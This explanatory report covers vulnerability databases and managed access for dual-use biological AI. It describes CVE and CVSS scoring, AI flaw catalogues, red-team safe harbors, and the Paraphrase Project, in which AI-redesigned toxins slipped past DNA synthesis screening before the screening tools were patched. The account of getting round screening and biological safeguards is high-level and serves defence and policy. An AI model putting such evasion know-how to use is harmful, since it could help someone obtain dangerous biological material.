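# Vulnerability databases and managed access for dual-use biological AI

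## What biological AI does and why access to it is disputed

Biological AI tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences or whole genomes, to predict how biological systems behave or design new ones. Researchers use them to look for drugs, develop vaccines and trace the genetic causes of disease. Some of these tools could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and scientists, companies and governments disagree about how to limit that risk. One proposed response is vulnerability databases, which record weaknesses in biological and AI safeguards so that people can fix them. Another is managed access, which restricts a model or dataset to users who meet stated criteria, with stricter criteria where the risk is higher.

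### What the tools do

The best-known biological AI tool is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and much of what it does depends on its shape. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on shapes that laboratories had already worked out. Given a new amino acid sequence, AlphaFold predicts the shape in minutes or hours, which gives researchers a starting point for experiments that might otherwise have taken months or years. Randolph mentions work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops among its uses in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026). DeepMind has disbanded the team, but the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) still offers more than 260 million predicted structures for free in its *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Many proteins change shape as they work, and those changes are still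 hard to predict.

Vaccine design builds directly on this. A vaccine exposes the immune system to an antigen, usually a piece of the virus, and works best if the antigen holds the right shape. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the small changes that stabilize the coronavirus spike protein came from years of laboratory work on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Vaccine makers were fortunate to have them ready when Covid-19 arrived, but researchers still waited six weeks after the release of the new virus's genetic sequence for a measured structure of its spike. Current tools could predict the structure of a similar protein in hours and propose new ways to stabilize it. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge announced a successful human test of a vaccine that its makers want to work against a wide range of viruses, including those behind SARS,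 MERS and Covid-19. *The University of Cambridge says it successfully tested a vaccine* (Tate, 2026) describes its antigen as the first designed exclusively by AI.

Genome models treat DNA as a text with a four-letter alphabet. AlphaGenome 2, which DeepMind released in November 2026, takes in a stretch of a million letters and predicts how changing one of them would alter gene activity in a particular type of cell. This is useful because, as Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues explain in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, most variants linked to disease lie outside genes. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip maker NVIDIA, can generate DNA sequences as well as analyse them. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters, roughly the length of 3,000 human genomes. In *Evo 2 writes the book of life across all domains*,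 Ying (2026) describes it as fully open source. Researchers have used Evo 2 and its predecessor to generate complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, learn from broad data and can discuss many subjects, including biology. A user can ask a question in ordinary language and get an explanation, a plan or advice on a failed experiment. The advice can be good. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on one test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own fields.

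A biological AI tool usually takes in a sequence or a structure and returns another one, or a score. A company can train a chatbot to refuse requests that look malicious, but a genome model receives only a DNA sequence, which doesn't show what the user wants. Chan and colleagues conclude that protection has to come mostly from outside the model, through access controls and checks before anyone turns a design into a physical molecule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

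The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. General-purpose models now work as agents, using other software to carry out multi-step tasks, and they can operate biological AI tools for users who don't know how. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, and few people have studied it.

### Code, data and weights

What someone can do with a model depends on which parts of it they have. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, distinguishes the code, which sets out the model's architecture and algorithms, from the training data, which are the examples the model learns from, and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. A scientist who has only the code can judge the method but has no working model. A competent user with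 the code and the data can train an equivalent model if they can pay for the computing, which may be too expensive for a large model. Someone with the code and the weights already has the trained model.

A developer who releases all three gives up control of the model. Users can run it on their own machines, share it, remove its safeguards, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The developer sees none of this and cannot recall the model. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. Nobody can make users install a corrected version, either. Most of this also applies to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data private.

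With access through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), the model stays on its host's computers, and the user submits a sequence and gets back an answer. The host can log requests, look into an unusual volume of them, flag designs that involve a high-risk pathogen, and cut a user off. If the host finds a fault, one repair fixes it for everybody. An API is also easier for many scientists to use, since they need neither powerful computers nor the skill to set the model up, and Carter and Butchello argue that a well-run API can reach more people than a free download would. It is less suitable for those who want to inspect or rebuild the model, or to repeat someone else's result exactly.

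Developers often combine hosted access with downloadable models. DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2 that also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, but limits downloads to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly releases a smaller version for academic researchers.

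### Dual use, information hazards and screening

Dual-use tools and research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and in biology the two often require the same knowledge. A tool that helps vaccine developers assess how deadly a new virus is, or how readily it spreads between people, could help someone else design a worse variant. Biologists had this problem long before AI, and US policy has a category, dual-use research of concern, for work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health on a large scale. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues want those who test AI models to learn from that experience and to look first for capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, since almost all biological research carries minimal risk. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI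 had designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory, though they think the barriers are getting lower.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Scientists usually think correct results should be public, but an account of how to make a virus spread more easily is an exception, and so, sometimes, is an account of how well an AI model can help with that task. Researchers who measure that help often substitute harmless procedures for dangerous ones, partly to comply with the law and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and some evaluators withhold their results altogether. Outsiders therefore have to debate the size of the risk without seeing part of the evidence for it.

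Synthesis screening applies when a digital design is made into a physical molecule. That step matters because AI seems to help people more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which the language models of mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with such models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Newer models may help more with laboratory work, but a design still has to become DNA or RNA before it can do anything, and laboratories commonly order DNA and RNA from specialist companies.

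Those companies compare each order with sequences of concern, which are genetic sequences judged to help make a pathogen or toxin harmful, and verify that the customer is legitimate. For a risky order, a company may ask for proof of the customer's institution and a signature from its biosafety officer. Most large companies follow a voluntary protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. Under a US framework issued in April 2024, federal agencies were to require the researchers they fund to buy only from companies that screen, but a new administration revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025. Screening relies heavily on resemblance to known hazards, and AI can design proteins that function similarly but have less familiar sequences. Benchtop synthesis machines may also bypass the companies' checks unless their makers build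 screening into them.

### Recording weaknesses and managing access

Limits like these are vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that let someone defeat a safeguard, whether in software, an AI model or biological screening. A vulnerability database is meant to get them fixed. It helps maintainers learn what is wrong with a safeguard, lets others who rely on that safeguard know about the weakness, and keeps researchers from repeatedly rediscovering it. Software engineers have kept public catalogues of this kind since the 1990s.

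Managed access is meant to lower the chance that someone who would misuse a dangerous tool can get it, and to help the host monitor how people use it. The life sciences already have versions of it. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms, and human genome data often come with much stricter conditions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework for AI models would match the checks on users to the model's risk. For the data that go into these models, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into tiers called Biosecurity Data Levels.

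A database of biological weaknesses would itself need managed access. An entry explaining how a screening system fails would help both the company that runs the system and anyone trying to get past it. Publishing a software flaw becomes less dangerous once most users have installed the fix. A biological weakness may take much longer to fix, and a weakness in an open-weight model may remain permanently in the copies people already hold. The entry would stay hazardous for as long as the weakness remained. Access to this kind of information has already been restricted on a small scale. After the Paraphrase Project, a Microsoft-led study of weaknesses in synthesis screening, the team judged some of its data and tools too risky to publish openly. Microsoft arranged tiered access to them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

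People who accept these points still disagree about who should be told of a weakness. Telling only the firms that can fix it makes an attacker less likely to find out. However, outsiders then cannot tell whether those firms fixed it, and a firm that nobody thought to warn stays exposed.

People also disagree about who should use the models and data. Restrictions can block legitimate users. Expert vaccine researchers told the National Academies that they wanted to use the AlphaFold 3 API against mpox but could not get access for several weeks, because its developers had planned to block the design of certain viral sequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Supporters of managed access reply that without it a host cannot detect misuse at all. Much of the field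 is already open. One survey assessed 57 leading biological AI tools in detail and found that about 13 had high potential for misuse, 8 of which were fully open source.

People also disagree about who should decide who gets access. At present the developer mostly decides, often by default and without assessing the risk. Funders, journals, synthesis companies and governments each control only part of the path from a dataset to a finished molecule. Whoever decides will have to judge which unfamiliar applicants to trust, and will sometimes refuse a scientist with a good reason to ask.

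## The case for a public catalogue of weaknesses, as in software

People in computer security argued for a long time about whom to tell of a weakness, and most came to favour telling everyone, usually after giving the maker some time to prepare a fix. The security writer Bruce Schneier set out the reasoning in a 2007 essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Companies often ignored vulnerabilities that researchers reported only to them, because an insecure product mostly harms its users and a vulnerability nobody has heard of does the company little harm. Publication gives the company a reason to act, because it brings bad press and angry customers. Schneier also thought secrecy gave less protection than it seemed to, because attackers search for vulnerabilities too, and customers can't guard against ones they don't know about.

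There is some evidence that publishing a weakness puts pressure on software makers to fix it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This doesn't settle whether customers were safer overall, since publication also informs attackers and a fix protects only those who install it.

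A public list also gives everyone the same name for the same problem. A developer who reads about an error in a rival's product can look for it in their own.

### How a vulnerability gets a number

The main list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it with funding from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Someone who finds a vulnerability normally reports it to the software's maker first. A CVE Numbering Authority then assigns it a CVE number. Many large software companies are authorities for their own products, and MITRE assigns numbers for products that no other authority covers.

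The CVE number CVE-2017-0144 refers to a vulnerability in the file-sharing part of Microsoft Windows. A CVE record describes the problem, names the affected product and versions, and links to at least one public reference, often the maker's notice. It doesn't normally include working attack code. Before CVE, two security products might list the same vulnerability under different names, and an administrator couldn't easily tell whether there was one problem or two.

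A CVE number doesn't prove that a vulnerability is real. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog checked 55 CVE entries from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries had still reached the US government's database.

That database is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record by adding a severity score, a category for the underlying mistake, further references, and a machine-readable list of affected products. The product list takes the most work and is the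 most useful for automation, because a company's scanning software can compare it with an inventory of what the company runs and flag any match. In the 30 days before 7 April 2026, the NVD had about 300,000 users.

Some legal duties also rely on the numbers. CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and US civilian agencies must address anything on it within two weeks.

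### Deadlines

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and waits for a fix before telling anyone else. A maker that does not want to pay for a fix could leave the finder waiting indefinitely, so many finders set a deadline. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) quotes CISA's rule that it may publish "as early as 45 days after the initial attempt to contact the vendor". CISA can do so whether or not a fix exists. Because the 45 days start with the attempt to make contact, a maker cannot delay publication by not answering. Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, generally allows 90 days.

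If the maker misses the deadline, the vulnerability becomes public before anyone has fixed it. Supporters accept this because makers would soon ignore a deadline that finders never enforced, and because customers who know about a problem can often reduce their risk while they wait for a fix, for example by switching off the affected feature. Finders can also apply some of the pressure without publishing the details. In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of privately reporting a vulnerability, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while withholding technical information until later.

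Some companies also pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who report weaknesses. Millett gives the example of Google, which has offered more than $31,000 for certain reports. The rewards give people a reason to go to the software's maker instead of selling the information elsewhere. Millett doubts that a countdown to public disclosure suits weaknesses in biological screening, which may have no fix.

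### How severity scoring works

Administrators can't fix everything at once, so the catalogues attach a severity score from 0 to 10. The standard method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a nonprofit that supports computer security response teams. Version 3.1 starts from eight ratings: four describe how easy the attack is, three describe the damage, and one, called scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system whose security the attacker broke.

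Take a vulnerability that an attacker can exploit over the internet without an account. The attack works reliably, no user has to click on anything, and the damage stays within the same system. It gives the attacker full control, so the confidentiality of the data, its integrity and the availability of the system are all lost completely. CVSS gives each of those total losses the value 0.56. The impact term is:

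6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The exploitability term multiplies a constant by the values for network access (0.85), low complexity (0.77), no privileges needed (0.85) and no user action needed (0.85):

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The two add up to 9.76. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.8, in the "critical" band that starts at 9.0.

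If the attack requires administrator privileges, the value for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.27 and the score drops to 7.2. If it requires no privileges and exposes all the data but does not affect integrity or availability, the score is 7.5. Total loss of one property is therefore enough for a high score here, and losing the other two as well adds only 2.3 points.

The group that maintains CVSS sorted a set of real vulnerabilities by severity, then hired mathematicians to find a formula that roughly reproduced the sorting. The formula's constants come from this fit, not from any theory of computer security. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, tested how closely the formula matched expert judgment. Twelve experts from the group compared 66 types of vulnerability, which together covered 90% of those in the NVD. The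 formula's scores were on average 0.13 points, and at most 0.40 points, from the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined ranking.

The formula represents its makers' opinions well, but people may still disagree about the ratings that go into it. The Office of Inspector General had three of its specialists score 69 vulnerabilities, with two specialists scoring each one. Both specialists agreed on all eight ratings for only 8 of the vulnerabilities (12%). This is a strict test, because two people can differ on one rating and still get similar scores. NIST also replied that its own analysts have months of training and check each other's work. Even so, giving scores to a decimal place suggests more precision than the method has.

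The score also barely reflects whether anyone can fix the problem. Version 3.1 lets users adjust the basic score for changing circumstances, and an official fix multiplies it by 0.95, which lowers the 9.8 to 9.4. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, drops this adjustment. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, it also replaces the single rating for scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. A new rating covers conditions that must already be in place for an attack to work, and another distinguishes attacks that need a user only to be present from those that need the user to do something. Scorers can also note, without changing the score, whether people could be hurt, whether an attacker could automate the attack and how easily the system would recover. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the designers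 replaced the formula by grouping about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 sets for scoring.

### Two catalogues under strain

Both catalogues depend on a few US government contracts. In April 2025 MITRE announced that its contract for CVE was about to expire and that it would add no new entries after 16 April. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) quotes MITRE's warning that a break in service would damage national databases, security products and responses to attacks. CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last moment, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA later said that the problem was contract administration and that it had never been short of money. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated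 the contract, and that CVE appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget.

The NVD fared worse. CISA had provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half the database's funding, but didn't renew it. In February 2024 the contract for the NVD's analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team wasn't fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. The Office of Inspector General considered one weekday a reasonable time to enrich vulnerabilities that attackers were already using, but NIST took longer in 34% of cases. CISA had meanwhile started its own enrichment programme, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

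In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE record in the NVD. Its analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen by 263% since 2020 (NIST, 2026). The NVD still lists every record, but analysts now concentrate on vulnerabilities that could do widespread damage, starting with those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. NIST has set aside most of the old backlog.

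The number of new entries has kept growing. The inspector general expected just over 60,000 in 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD for this kind of research, according to Poireault (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

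Numbering has kept up with the growth better than expert review has, because many organisations share the work of assigning numbers, while expert review relied on one small team. The backlog has also made some users trust the NVD less. The inspector general surveyed security professionals who had signed an open letter of complaint, and 75% said they relied on the database less than before. The signatories aren't a neutral sample, but 80% of them also said that the NVD provides information they can't get elsewhere.

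VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of catalogued vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable as the total has grown. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) recommends that security teams consider evidence of exploitation, how exposed their own systems are and how much harm an attack would do, as well as severity.

### Catalogues for AI

CVE already covers the ordinary software that runs AI models, but it is less suited to the models' behaviour. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice when a user words a request in a certain way may contain no faulty line of code, and several companies' models may share the weakness because the companies trained them in similar ways.

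The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a nonprofit called the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, follows the CVE model most closely. It assigns numbers to general types of AI failure and attaches reports of particular cases. It covers ethical and performance problems, such as biased output, as well as security. AVID is far smaller than CVE, and no government requires anyone to act on its entries.

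MITRE's ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access to a model or stealing it, and illustrates them with case studies. Security teams use it to plan tests and to describe attacks in the same terms. Since 2024 MITRE has also run a scheme in which member organisations share anonymised accounts of AI incidents, which is closer to managed access than to a public list.

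Incident databases record harm that has happened or nearly happened. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects public reports, mostly from the press, and groups those about the same event under one number. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 AI incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news stories. Both help show what goes wrong, but they usually miss incidents that no journalist hears about, and news stories rarely explain the technical cause well enough for another developer to check for it.

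None of these catalogues has the supporting tools and rules that make CVE effective. A company can't scan its systems for an AVID entry as it can for a CVE number, and developers face no deadline to act on an entry.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed building part of such a system for AI. It uses "flaw" to cover security vulnerabilities and other problems, such as unsafe or discriminatory behaviour. At the time, someone who found a flaw in an AI model might email one company, post about it on social media or keep quiet. Under the proposal, testers would fill in a standard report identifying the system and version, how the flaw appears and which policy it breaks. Companies would run disclosure programmes broad enough to accept these reports. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw, because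 a tester usually can't know which other models are affected.

The same proposal calls for legal protection for testers. Companies' terms of service often forbid what testers have to do, such as trying to get harmful output from a model, and a company can close a tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same authors, asked companies to promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law. But the policy is about security, so it may not cover tests for biased or dangerous answers, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

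Some AI companies now pay outsiders to test their safeguards but don't always publish the findings. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could defeat the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent with a single general method. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so although OpenAI could fix the weaknesses they found, other developers would not learn of those weaknesses from them.

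### Fixes and who installs them

Publication helps defenders most when a fix exists and users can install it. Microsoft released a fix for the Windows vulnerability CVE-2017-0144 in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used the vulnerability to lock computers around the world that still lacked the fix, including many in British hospitals. Old vulnerabilities stay useful to attackers for years. In the first week of September 2026, sensor data published by Zero Day Clock still showed attempts to exploit vulnerabilities from 2017 and 2018.

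AI has made it more dangerous to delay installing security fixes. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers who quickly exploit vulnerabilities that software makers have already fixed and announced. They think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program and identify the vulnerability that was fixed. Users therefore have less time to install the fix, but the case for publication still holds, because attackers can learn about the vulnerability from the fix even without a catalogue entry.

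A hosted AI model can meet both conditions. Once the host has fixed a weakness, a public entry describing it gives an attacker little to use against that model, though it may still help against a competitor's. Existing copies of an open-weight model, however, may never get the fix.

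## The case for telling only those who can fix a biological weakness

Some biosecurity specialists think that anyone who finds a weakness in biological screening should report it privately to those who can fix it, and that the full details may never be safe to publish. They object mainly to the deadlines software researchers set for publishing flaws, since some biological weaknesses may have no fix.

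Millett gives several reasons for treating biology differently from software. A virus that spreads by itself could do harm on a different scale from a computer virus, and people can't change their bodies as they might change an operating system. Fewer people also need to hear about a biological weakness. A limited number of companies make most synthetic DNA, so someone who finds a weakness in screening can warn many of them privately, whereas millions of organisations may run a faulty piece of software, and a public notice is often the only practical way to reach them. This difference in numbers may shrink as more laboratories buy benchtop synthesis machines.

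### Five things not to do

Piers Millett leads the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the nonprofit that holds the restricted data from Microsoft's study of synthesis screening. His 2024 article lists five things not to do after discovering a weakness in a screening tool. He chose to write about bad behaviour because he thought good behaviour would be much harder to define.

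He warns against publishing a weakness that nobody has fixed, since this helps anyone trying to get past screening and gives defenders nothing to install. He doesn't want finders to keep quiet, though. Toolmakers, policymakers and biosecurity professionals may all need to know, and a finder can give each a different amount of detail.

Millett also warns against setting an impossible deadline. A deadline may work well for ordinary software faults in a screening tool, but a weakness that would let someone obtain dangerous DNA may take far longer to repair than software engineers usually allow. He leaves open whether a longer deadline would be suitable.

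People who find a weakness should not demand payment before reporting it. Large software companies can afford rewards, but the developers of screening tools often have a tiny fraction of their resources. It is also unclear which findings would deserve a reward. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a tool is at fault if it lets through a gene that could be hazardous but that no law controls.

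No one should test a screening tool without permission from its developer or the company that uses it. An unannounced test looks the same as an attempt to buy something dangerous. Prosecutors rarely charge people who look for software flaws in good faith, but biosecurity testers may not get the same treatment, because the laws against weapons of mass destruction are very different. If the tester asks first, the two sides can agree on confidentiality and tell the police or other officials about the test.

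The last warning is against making the hazard in a laboratory to prove it is real. Possessing the material may be a crime, even for someone who wants to improve screening. A successful demonstration also makes the information more dangerous, because it confirms that the idea works. Millett thinks that if anyone has to do such work, it should probably be professional threat assessors working under security classification.

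These rules leave the finder with little leverage. A toolmaker can refuse permission for a test, or accept a report and do nothing, and the finder has no deadline to enforce. Millett acknowledges that no one has settled who should decide in such cases, and calls for a reporting process that both the cybersecurity and biosecurity communities would accept as legitimate.

### The unilateralist's curse

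Millett's warnings are meant for individuals because one person can make a weakness public. He calls this a classic case of the unilateralist's curse, in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, even if most of the group thinks it unwise. Whether someone takes the action then depends on the most optimistic member's judgement.

Suppose ten researchers independently find the same weakness, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each thinks carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes, which the others can't undo. With twenty researchers, that chance rises to 88%.

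Millett cites an article that applied the idea to horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A Canadian team rebuilt the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA and published its work in 2018, although other scientists worried that this would make smallpox easier to recreate.

The usual remedy is for researchers to consult each other before acting and give weight to each other's views. The calculation above assumes that they make mistakes independently, which is less likely when they share evidence. But a group can also be too cautious. If all ten researchers had to agree before anyone could publish a useful warning, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block the warning 65% of the time. The curse is a good reason for researchers to decide together, but it doesn't determine what they should decide.

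### The Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project is the best-documented attempt to tell only those who can fix a biological weakness about it. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI protein design software could produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that synthesis screening did not reliably recognise.

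They took the problem to the leaders of two large synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and showed a draft paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government. In The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Horvitz recalls a White House biosecurity official telling him of the draft, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and adopted their usual approach to newly discovered software flaws, in which a small emergency response team keeps a flaw confidential while working on a fix. According to Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided whom to include by reasoning that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, said of such people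 that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

Wittmann said in a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. The team had started with a single toxin, so it then tested whether the fixes worked on a wider set of 72 toxins and viral proteins. Around July 2024, after about ten months of confidential work, it told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium what the weakness was and where to get the updated software.

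Before the fixes, some tools flagged almost none of the altered proteins that seemed most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that the updated tools caught all but a small fraction of these proteins.

The team used computer predictions to judge which proteins were likely to work and never made any of them, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, says in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that laboratory tests would be an important check on the size of the threat. He adds that treaties against biological weapons might forbid such tests.

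Much the same team gave the updated tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that current design software may not be good enough to get a working protein past the updated screening. But they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design software improves, and the tools that might replace it aren't ready for routine use.

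A software fix normally closes a flaw for good, but the fixes from the Paraphrase Project may last only until protein design software improves. Someone will then have to look for weaknesses again. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at Twist and chairs the gene synthesis consortium's board, would like such a study every six months. Each one would produce new results that might be too sensitive to publish.

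### Publishing the results

The team fixed the weakness in a week or two but took more than a year and a half to decide what to say about it. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat the work and build better defences. Others thought nobody should ever share such information because the possible consequences were so severe.

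*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the aim was to prevent some people from reproducing it. The team then proposed withholding the most sensitive material from the published paper and letting IBBIS decide who could see it. *Science* accepted this and published the paper on 2 October 2025. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), this may be the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

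The authors considered what a malicious person could do with each piece of information, and whether publishing it would add much to what that person could already do with freely available software. Under this test they could release a good deal, and the paper in *Science* includes many details left out of a preliminary version in December 2024. Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors and then the technical lead at IBBIS, said that even the preliminary version had persuaded some protein designers who had found earlier, vaguer warnings less convincing.

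The authors sorted the remaining material into three tiers:

| Tier | What it contains | Why the authors withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | The altered protein sequences | They might save a malicious person some work |
| Middle | The sequences, with a record of which ones screening caught | The record might save considerably more work |
| Highest | The software that produced the results | It would provide the whole process ready-made |

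Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and anyone it approves signs an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said the designers wanted most people with a good reason to get access, so they concentrated on what should rule someone out. Applicants who don't belong to a recognised institution can explain why. If the committee refuses a request, it gives its reasons, which the applicant can dispute.

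The arrangement also has to outlast the people who made it. IBBIS can remove the restrictions on material once the risk has fallen. If IBBIS closes or can't continue as custodian, another trusted organisation is to take over. The Microsoft team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity. It is modelled on the funding of a Stanford University study of AI, which is meant to continue for as long as the university exists.

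IBBIS is quite new, having been launched by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2024 with headquarters in Geneva, according to NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science*. Alexanian helped to write the paper while working at IBBIS, so a scientist who wants to check the paper's claims must apply to an organisation that took part in the study. The committee may still treat a critic fairly, but critics would find it easier to trust a custodian that had no part in the research.

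### Weaknesses that many tools share

The Paraphrase team had to coordinate with several toolmakers because their tools shared a weakness. Shared weaknesses seem to be common. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the weaknesses researchers most often study tend to appear in several tools at once. These weaknesses come from changes in biological knowledge and from problems in how people organise and label public data.

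Two companies' screening tools may share no code, but if biologists discover that an apparently harmless gene helps a virus cause disease, both tools become outdated at the same time. An error in a public database can likewise affect every tool that relies on it.

This makes disclosure harder than it is for a flaw in a single program. The finder has to tell all the toolmakers, and if one announces its fix early, it exposes the others. The toolmakers also have to agree on what their tools should catch, which is a question for biologists as much as for programmers.

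Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi run the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), which IBBIS hosts. The SBRC dates from 2024 and grew out of a working group of the gene synthesis consortium. Its more than 30 member organisations include all the major providers of screening tools and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies.

The SBRC's main job is to maintain a shared definition of sequences of concern. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes a standard that sorts sequences into three categories and marks where experts are uncertain. By 2026 the standard covered more than 1.1 million sequences. It helps answer Millett's question about what counts as a fault, because a tool that misses a sequence on the agreed list has clearly failed.

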